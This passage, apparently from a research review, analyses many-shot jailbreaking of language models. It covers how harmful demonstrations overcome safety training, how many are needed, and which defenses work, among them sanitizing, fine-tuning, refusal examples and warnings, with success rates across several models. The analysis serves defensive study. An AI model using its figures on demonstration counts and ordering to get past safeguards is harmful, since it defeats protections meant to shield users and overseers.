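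Wolf and colleagues also used different text layouts for the two versions of the model. They separated the chat model's statements with the markers that normally enclose a user's instruction. These markers have no special meaning for the pretrained model, so for that model they used a full stop and a new line. The chat model had stayed agreeable when tested with this second layout, whereas the pretrained model quickly adopted the unwanted behavior. This is the only layout used with both models, and the result is hard to reconcile with a higher Δ after training.

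Research on harmless tasks points toward a lower Δ. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models have less in-context steerability than the pretrained models they came from, meaning they are worse at adapting their responses to examples in the prompt. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that this loss grows with the amount of training pressure and connects it to what it calls "recognition loss". If that term means that models become worse at recognizing the behavior that examples demonstrate, each example carries less evidence.

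Lower accuracy after a fixed number of examples could also come from a stronger prior. *Spectrum Tuning* offers three possible explanations: instruction tuning creates priors that are hard to override with examples, models train too much on tasks with a single right answer, or they become too specialized in particular benchmarks. The experiment used sequences of at most 1,024 tokens, which leaves room for only a few long examples. Researchers would need to follow accuracy over many more examples to tell a stronger prior from weaker evidence, because a model with a strong prior would start lower but eventually catch up.

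The effect may also depend on the task. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generally learned better from examples than the base model did, except on harmful requests. In Dai and Patel's experiment, preference training changed the effect of demonstrations on OLMo, not just the model's starting point. Before this training, OLMo became more compliant with harmful requests after seeing harmless ones answered, and afterward it did not.

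### An experiment that flattened the curve

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* provides the strongest evidence that training can weaken the effect of demonstrations. The study, which replicated the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, tested two defenses separately and together.

The first was input sanitizing. A chat model's prompt contains tags that mark which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. A company that hosts a model can delete these tags from anything a user submits, so demonstrations no longer look like the assistant's earlier replies. A user can still label the speakers in some other way.

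The second was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Some were long prompts with 8 to 65 demonstrations of insults, or 8 to 49 of compliance with harmful requests, followed by a good final response. Half of these used the standard tags and half used substitutes. The model trained only on the final response, so it did not practice producing the bad ones. The rest were ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve conversational ability and in-context learning.

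The table gives the percentage of responses that two AI judges considered inappropriate, averaged over the judges, after 48 demonstrations (28 for the third set of harmful requests). The last column shows how much the logarithm of the NLL per token changed each time the number of demonstrations doubled, after fine-tuning and with the standard tags in place. A negative number means adding demonstrations still made the unwanted response more likely.

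| Test set | Original model | Sanitizing only | Fine-tuning only | Both | Slope after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 45 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.011 |
| Harmful requests, second set | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.010 |
| Harmful requests, third set | 21.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | +0.002 |
| Insults | 96.5 | 63.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | +0.001 |

Fine-tuning made the slopes significantly flatter on all four sets. On three of them, demonstrations no longer made the unwanted response more likely. Two of those three, the second and third sets of harmful requests, came from sources outside the training data, so the model had not just memorized particular requests.

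Sanitizing alone stopped nearly all harmful compliance but worked less well against insults, where it raised the NLL and left the slope at −0.013, the same as in the original model. The researchers suspect that sanitizing worked partly because an 8-billion-parameter model may be too weak to understand the substitute labels, which a larger model might understand.

The study equates the slope with the exponent a, but because written answers have a large floor, a flatter line could also come from a lower C or a higher K. Whichever parameter changed, a slope near zero still means that demonstrations had almost no effect over the lengths tested.

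### The cost to ordinary in-context learning

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* also tested whether the training damaged in-context learning, as Anil and colleagues had feared it might. The prompt contained no instructions, so the model could learn the task only from examples. Each example paired a sequence of 16 ones and zeros with a sequence of the words "odds" and "evens". With 1 to 64 examples, the fine-tuned model performed almost exactly as well as the original.

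Fine-tuning also left the model's other abilities mostly intact. Its score on a standard conversation test went from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a difference well within chance. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests that sounded harmful, and it refused truly harmful ones at least as often as before.

Safety training mainly worsened the model's responses in long, harmless conversations. In direct comparisons, the AI judges preferred the original model's responses between 52% and 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's between 18% and 23%. The fine-tuned model gave fewer explanations and lists. The judges did not find its responses inappropriate, and on one set of harmful requests they strongly preferred its refusals, which were less generic. The researchers expect that training on more ordinary conversations, with more variety, would reduce the loss of style.

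A single task with ones and zeros is a narrow test of in-context learning. The model can still pick up a mechanical rule, an ability that the number puzzles in the training data may have helped preserve. The task doesn't test whether the model can still adopt a harmless but unusual personality from examples, which would be closer to both the behavior that the training suppressed and the kind of steerability that *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* finds has declined.

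### Why the two training experiments differ

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* attributes its flatter slopes to the training prompts with substitute tags. The researchers say the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set without these prompts. Varying the tags may have taught the model to respond to the pattern of bad examples instead of to particular formatting.

Safety training may also have taught the model to treat demonstrations as text supplied by a user, which would make them weak evidence about the assistant, like the documents in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Training the model to also predict the bad responses as part of the user's text made the slopes very flat, which supports this interpretation. The researchers had hoped this variant would help the model better distinguish real assistant replies from imitations, but they abandoned it because the model might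 also learn to produce the bad responses itself.

The studies also differ in the length of their training prompts. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 demonstrations and tested on up to 30. The later study trained on up to 65 and tested on up to 48, so it never tested the model on more demonstrations than it had seen in training. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Anil and colleagues reported no flattening anywhere between 1 and 30 demonstrations. Their models had trained on about two thirds of that range, measured on a logarithmic axis.

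The flat slopes may therefore not continue in longer prompts. On the first set of harmful requests, where fine-tuning left a negative slope, the study projects that the model would start to give inappropriate responses again at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. The study describes this as four times the model's context window of 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on prompts of up to about 131,000 tokens, so a 32,000-token prompt would fit.

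The developer's training may have lowered Δ in GPT-OSS-20B, which stayed resistant through 128 demonstrations in Dai and Patel's 2026 experiment. Compliance rates alone can't confirm this, because they would also stay near zero until the prompt approached the crossover if training had only raised L. Measuring the NLL would distinguish the two explanations, since it would keep falling with more demonstrations if L were high but stay level if Δ were zero.

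All these methods require access to the model's weights and additional computation. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) avoids both by placing its defense in the prompt.

### From short training prompts to long ones

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training on short attacks can protect a model against longer ones. This would be useful because training on long prompts takes more compute. According to their main result, protecting against an attack of length M requires training only on attacks with a length proportional to √M. To protect against attacks 100 times as long, the training attacks would need to be only 10 times as long.

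The theory uses a simplified one-layer transformer that learns linear regression from N examples in its prompt. An attacker adds M further examples at the end and changes their inputs to make the prediction as wrong as possible. Anwar and colleagues had let the attacker use numbers of any size, but Fu and colleagues limit the change to each input, since a real attacker has to choose from a fixed vocabulary. The model trains against M_train altered examples and then faces M_test of them. If d is the number of features in each input, the error is at most of the order of

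d + d²/N + N²·M_test²/M_train⁴.

The last term stays the same if M_train grows in proportion to √M_test, which gives the square-root rule. This rule keeps the bound from getting worse as attacks get longer, but the guarantee can still be weak because the factor of N² can make the bound large. For example, when N = 100 and M_test = 100, the last term is 1 if the model trains on 100 altered examples, but 10,000 if it trains on 10. The bound also assumes that the number of altered examples is at most of the same order as N. A prompt made up almost entirely of unwanted demonstrations would violate that assumption.

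Fu and colleagues then tested five open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights against adversarial suffixes, which are strings of tokens that a program optimizes and adds to a harmful request. They trained the models on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment.

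On all five models, the success rate of the attack used in training had a correlation above 0.7 with √M_test/M_train. Results for four other suffix attacks were mixed, and none of the four correlations was significant on Llama 3 8B. In some cases this was because training had already reduced the success rate to almost zero. A positive correlation is only weak evidence for the square root, because a success rate that depended on M_test/M_train would also correlate with √M_test/M_train.

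Training on longer suffixes did not consistently improve protection against one attack that uses no suffixes. That attack succeeded 84% of the time on Vicuna before training and between 42% and 55% of the time afterwards. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that attacks with and without suffixes may work differently.

Demonstrations also differ from suffixes, because the tokens of a suffix work together as one optimized string, while each demonstration adds a separate piece of evidence. If the square-root rule applied to demonstrations, training on 10 should give substantial protection at 100. Anil and colleagues trained models on up to 10 demonstrations, and in prompts of up to 30, additional demonstrations were still as effective as they had been before the training.

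The two-component mixture suggests a reason. Suppose that each demonstration adds 1 nat and that training rewards a model for responding well after up to 10 demonstrations. The model could learn to ignore demonstrations, which would lower Δ to zero and protect it at every length. But it could do almost as well on the training prompts by raising L to 15. The unwanted component's share would then still be under 1% after 10 demonstrations, but the crossover would come at 15. Training on these prompts would therefore favor the first solution only weakly.

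Longer training prompts make the second solution harder. To respond equally well after 65 demonstrations, the model would need an L of about 70, which corresponds to a π of around 10⁻³⁰. It may then be easier for training to reduce the effect of each demonstration than to make the behavior so improbable. This could partly explain why fine-tuning on up to 65 demonstrations flattened the curve and fine-tuning on up to 10 did not. If so, protection against long prompts depends on including some long prompts in the training data, even if they are much shorter than the longest the model will receive.

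## Refusals, warnings and instructions as opposing evidence

A prompt can also contain evidence for the trained behavior, such as examples of refusals. In the simplest theory, each refusal cancels one unwanted demonstration, and experiments with refusals at the start of the prompt come fairly close to this. But a short warning, or a single refusal at the end, can outweigh dozens or even hundreds of demonstrations, which the bounds cannot account for.

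### One refusal against one demonstration

By Bayes' rule, a refusal changes the log-odds in the same way as an unwanted demonstration but in the opposite direction. If each is worth Δ nats, then after n demonstrations and m refusals

log-odds = −L + Δn − Δm,

and the crossover point rises from L/Δ to L/Δ + m. A model that needs 10 demonstrations on their own needs 15 if the prompt also contains five refusals. The terms simply add up, so it makes no difference whether the refusals come first, last or in between.

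The two kinds of example may not carry equal weight. In the earlier questionnaire example, with rates of 1% and 90%, a callous answer adds 4.5 nats but a kind answer subtracts only log 9.9, or 2.3 nats, so it takes two kind answers to cancel one callous one.

Each refusal offsets more demonstrations when later demonstrations are discounted. If the discount applies to refusals and demonstrations separately, then with s = 0.5 and L/Δ = 10, 20 refusals raise the crossover from 100 demonstrations to (10 + √20)², or about 209. Each refusal then offsets more than five demonstrations on average, because the extra demonstrations come after the first 100 and are discounted more heavily than the 20 refusals.

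### Aligning prompts and conversations

Developers often begin a model's input with a fixed text that encourages good behavior. Theorem 2 of Wolf and colleagues covers this case. If the aligning text has m sentences, the guaranteed length of the misaligning text grows by

(Δ′/Δ)·m + (σ/Δ)·√(m/δ) + 1

sentences over the length in Theorem 1. Here Δ′ is an upper limit on the average evidence per sentence, and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. The ratio Δ′/Δ appears because each aligning sentence might add as much as Δ′ nats, while each misaligning one is only sure to remove Δ.

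In one experiment on Llama 2 13B chat, Wolf and colleagues estimated Δ′/Δ at 1.5 and σ/Δ at 0.35. With δ = 0.1, an aligning text of 5 sentences adds 11 sentences to the length guaranteed to override it, one of 20 adds 36, and one of 100 adds about 162. The added length grows almost linearly, so a longer aligning text delays the override but doesn't prevent it.

When Wolf and colleagues added a default aligning prompt to the same model, the override took about one more sentence. This is compatible with the theorem, which gives only a sufficient length. But the result tests the theorem only loosely, because the theorem assumes that the aligning text is sampled from the wanted component, and a preset prompt usually consists of instructions.

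Theorem 3 extends the argument to conversations. If a user asks for a racist statement and the model declines, the refusal becomes part of the context for its next reply. Each aligned reply therefore adds evidence that the user must outweigh. With the same estimates, five replies of four sentences each add about 60 sentences to the guaranteed total. A prompt that contains only ready-made demonstrations does not need these extra sentences, because the model does not reply between demonstrations.

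### Why one or two safe examples should be enough

The harmful half of the theorem by Wei and colleagues gave the number of demonstrations that makes a model almost as harmful as its harmful component. The other half concerns safe demonstrations, in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. To bring the model's expected harmfulness to within ε of the safe component's, it is enough to have

m ≥ (1/Δ)·(log 2 + log 1/(1−π) + log 1/ε)

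of them. The prior enters as log 1/(1−π), where the harmful half has log 1/π. For π = 0.0001, the first is 0.0001 nats and the second is 9.2. With Δ = 5 and ε = 0.01, two safe demonstrations are enough, and with Δ = 10 one is.

But this prediction is weaker than it looks, because the theorem assumes a prompt with no harmful demonstrations. On such a prompt, a model with π = 0.0001 is already within 0.0001 of its safe component and needs no safe examples. To apply the formula to a model under attack, we have to replace π with the harmful component's share after the attack. The prior term becomes log 100, or 4.6 nats, if harmful demonstrations have raised that share to 99%, and 13.8 nats if they have raised it to 99.9999%. The number of safe examples needed therefore depends on how many harmful ones came before.

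Wei and colleagues tested one and two safe examples against attacks that use no demonstrations. Adversarial suffixes prepared on other models succeeded on Vicuna 60% of the time with no safe examples, 12% with one and 4% with two. Results were less consistent for an attack in which another language model rewrites the request: two examples cut its success rate from 26% to 2% on Llama 2, but only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna. Scores on a standard conversation test hardly changed, going from 6.68 to 6.59 out of 10 on Vicuna and from 8.89 to 9.24 on GPT-4.

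### Refusals at the start of the prompt

Wei and colleagues also tested safe and harmful examples together on Vicuna, with the safe examples first. If each safe example cancels one harmful one, ten harmful and two safe examples should have the same effect as eight harmful ones. The table compares the success rates predicted this way with the measured rates, in percent. The predictions are interpolated in log-odds between the rates measured without safe examples.

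| Harmful examples | No safe examples | One safe: predicted | One safe: measured | Two safe: predicted | Two safe: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 or less | 1 |
| 5 | 45 | 32 | 38 | 21 | 36 |
| 10 | 87 | 81 | 59 | 74 | 56 |

The prediction that one safe example cancels one harmful example works well when there is only one harmful example. With five harmful examples, the first safe example cancels only about half of one, and with ten it cancels nearly four. A second safe example adds little in either case, as we would expect if safe examples also repeat one another. Equal weights are therefore a rough approximation at best, but none of these results differs from the prediction by a factor of ten.

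Anil and colleagues tried the same defense on Claude 2.0 at a much larger scale, placing 20 refusals before prompts with up to 205 harmful demonstrations. With 205 demonstrations, the defense lowered the attack's success rate from 61% to 54%, and they describe it as only slightly effective.

If each refusal cancels one demonstration, the effect should be small here too, because 20 refusals against 205 demonstrations would leave the equivalent of 185. (According to the main text, this test used deceptive requests, but the appendix describes 256 questions from all categories. The 61% fits the appendix better, since Claude 2.0's average over the four categories was 59% and its rate for deception was 73%.) Interpolating between the four-category averages for 128 and 205 demonstrations gives a predicted rate of about 58%. The measured rate was 54%, and with 256 questions, chance could easily account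 for the difference. Taken at face value, the measured drop means that each refusal cancelled about two demonstrations. The defense failed because there were ten times as many demonstrations as refusals, so its failure is not evidence against the simple theory.

### A warning around the prompt

Anil and colleagues' other defense is much harder to reconcile with that theory. They added a paragraph before the prompt warning the model that the text might be meant to trick it and telling it that it was free to refuse. They also added a one-sentence reminder after the final query. With 205 demonstrations, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%.

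The warning lowered the log-odds by 4.3 nats, compared with 0.3 for the 20 refusals. Without a warning, Claude 2.0's average rate over the four categories was about 2% after 16 demonstrations, so a few sentences of warning offset roughly 190 demonstrations.

Wei and colleagues' theory cannot explain such an effect from a warning, because it treats only responses as evidence. In Wolf and colleagues' theory, a warning can also be evidence. But they estimate that each sentence supplies at least 5 nats, so 205 demonstrations would supply more than a thousand nats, and the warning would have to supply nearly as many.

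Anil and colleagues did not test the paragraph and the reminder separately, so it is unclear which part of the warning mattered. They also did not measure whether the warning made the model refuse harmless requests, and they recommend that future work do so.

### One refusal at the end

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tested the effect of position directly in May 2026. Its defense adds one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's final query. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of many-shot prompts on HarmBench requests.

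| Model | No defense | One refusal at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 |

The paper labels these as results for 32 demonstrations, but elsewhere it gives Qwen's undefended rate as 22.0% at 32 demonstrations and 39.5% only at the longest length. The baseline is therefore uncertain, though the reduction on the two open-weight models is large with either figure.

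When the researchers moved the same example to different positions on Llama, the success rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% in the middle of the demonstrations and 4.2% at the end. The log-odds of success fell by 0.2, 0.9 and 3.7 nats respectively, so the refusal had about 16 times as much effect at the end as at the start. In the same paper, inserting ten refusals by Wei and colleagues' method lowered the rate only to 55.0%.

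The defense had little effect on ordinary use. Llama's score on school mathematics problems went from 78.1 to 77.8. It refused slightly more harmless requests that sound harmful, going from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. Qwen had the largest increase in such refusals, from 1.6% to 3.2%.

The paper explains the defense by treating demonstrations as a temporary form of fine-tuning, an idea partly from Dherin and colleagues. As harmful demonstrations accumulate, the model's internal representation of the query moves away from the region it associates with harmful requests. A refusal is supposed to push the representation back strongly, because safety training taught the model to map many requests to the same few refusals.

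This explanation has two problems. If refusals were powerful in themselves, one at the start should have worked too. And in models of this kind, each token's representation depends only on the text before it, so an example placed after the query can change the response that follows but not the query's representation.

Placing the example after the query also introduces a confound. The prompt then ends with a request that has already been answered, so the model might not treat the user's query as still open. The success rates of two multi-turn attacks fell from as high as 100% to exactly 0% on all four models, which could be a sign of this. The unchanged mathematics score is evidence against it, since a model that ignored the query could not have solved the problems. The example's refusal also includes a reminder to follow security guidelines, so it is partly an instruction. The most useful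 comparison would place the same refusal after the last demonstration but before the query, but it is missing.

### Order and recency

Dai and Patel rearranged their 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations and put nothing after the query. On Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance was highest when the harmful demonstrations came last and lower when the two kinds alternated or appeared in random order. It was lowest, at nearly identical rates, when the harmful ones came first or in the middle. Order did not affect GPT-OSS-20B.

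If older evidence fades steadily at the rate used earlier for coin flips, the results for the middle and first positions are hard to explain. At that rate, each new demonstration multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.95. The harmful demonstrations then have a combined weight of 16.1 if they come last, 7.1 in the middle and 3.1 if they come first, so the middle position should have been clearly more effective than the first. A factor of 0.8 fits better because it brings the weights for both positions close to zero. But then almost nothing beyond the last 20 demonstrations counts, and compliance on Claude 2.0 was still rising at 205 demonstrations. These are different models, so both results may be right. The most recent examples may also add something beyond what all the examples contribute together, perhaps by indicating what kind of conversation is under way.

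In-context learning does not always favor the most recent examples. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites earlier work in which reordering demonstrations raised or lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by about 15 percentage points, and a finding that ChatGPT favored labels listed early. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examined the internals of small models as they learned from twelve labeled examples. Some attention heads favored the later examples, by 0.5 to 0.85 nats between the first and the last. Other heads, which the paper calls brakes, cancelled this effect, so reordering the examples made no difference on average, though it still moved the result by more than a nat on half of the individual prompts. When the researchers disabled 24 of the brakes, the model preferred whichever label came last.

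If those values in nats are attention scores, the last example receives about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first. Even without opposing evidence, that is much less than the 16-fold difference for the refusal on Llama, so ordinary recency probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Instructions against demonstrations

The bounds also leave out explicit instructions. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests instructions against demonstrations. A user tells the model to behave in a certain way, such as answering in a particular language, while up to 50 earlier replies in the conversation follow a different pattern. Across 13 models and 16 instructions, each model's average rate of following the instruction fell somewhere between 1% and 99%, a range too wide for any fixed number of demonstrations to offset an instruction equally in every model. The rate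 was largely unrelated to the models' general capability.

An instruction given late in a conversation seems able to override an earlier pattern. In one test, *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) gave a model a new instruction after 20,000 tokens of conversation that followed a contrary pattern. Versions of the model trained in seven different ways followed the new instruction 90% to 100% of the time.

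Position also matters when two instructions conflict. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. When realistic text surrounded the instructions, 25 of them followed the later instruction more than half the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed an earlier instruction from the operator, the company deploying the model, 76% to 85% of the time when the prompt contained little else, but 46% to 70% of the time in realistic text. A warning at the start of a long prompt may likewise become less effective, though the drop can be small. In *IHEval* (2025), models' scores for following formatting rules fell from 85.9 to 83.5 when the rules moved from the user's message to the system message at the start, and to 79.6 when an earlier exchange came in between.

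A single later sentence can also undo an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5 14B to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse". In sentences that called for "mouse", the average probability of "letter" rose from about 0% to 59%, and that of "mouse" fell from 18% to 2%. Adding one ordinary sentence about a mouse then made "mouse" the preferred word again. Without the instruction, intervening sentences had almost no effect.

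Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model interprets the instruction and the sentence in relation to each other. But they measured changes in probability, not log-odds, so simple addition of the two effects in log-odds could explain much of the result. A sentence that adds several nats to the log-odds of "mouse" over "letter" has no visible effect on the probabilities when "letter" is already near zero, but it can reverse the preference once the instruction has made "letter" likely.

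In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) found that telling models to put safety first reduced the broad misbehavior they learned from narrow examples, while telling them to put the context first increased it.

### Terms for position and instruction

The smallest change to the linear rule that could accommodate these results is

log-odds = −L − I + Σ wᵢ·Δᵢ,

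where I is the shift from an instruction, Δᵢ is the evidence from example i (negative for a refusal), and wᵢ is a weight that depends on the example's position. The bounds correspond to I = 0 and every wᵢ = 1. Once the weights differ, a count of demonstrations no longer determines the outcome, and N* is defined only for a particular arrangement of the prompt.

A warning might act as a fixed shift, like training that raises L. Or it might lead the model to ignore the demonstrations, which would lower every wᵢ toward zero, like training that lowers Δ.

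The published results do not distinguish between these possibilities, even though both late defenses kept working as prompts got longer. On Qwen, the success rate rose from 22.0% to 39.5% between 32 and 256 demonstrations without a defense, but stayed at or below about 3.5% with the late refusal. A fixed shift of 2.9 nats is consistent with this, because it would produce a rise from only 1.5% to 3.5%. For Claude 2.0 with a warning, a fixed shift of 4.3 nats would give about 1% at 128 demonstrations and 2% at 205, which would also look flat.

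If a warning shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, the number of further demonstrations needed to offset it depends heavily on how much later demonstrations are discounted. Between 128 and 205 demonstrations, the log-odds of Claude 2.0's average compliance rate rose by about 0.007 nats per demonstration. If that rate continued, it would take roughly 840 demonstrations to bring the warned model back to 61%. If the log-odds instead rise with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, as in Dai and Patel's statistical model, it would take about 10,000, which at 340 tokens each is too many for a million-token window, while 840 would fit.
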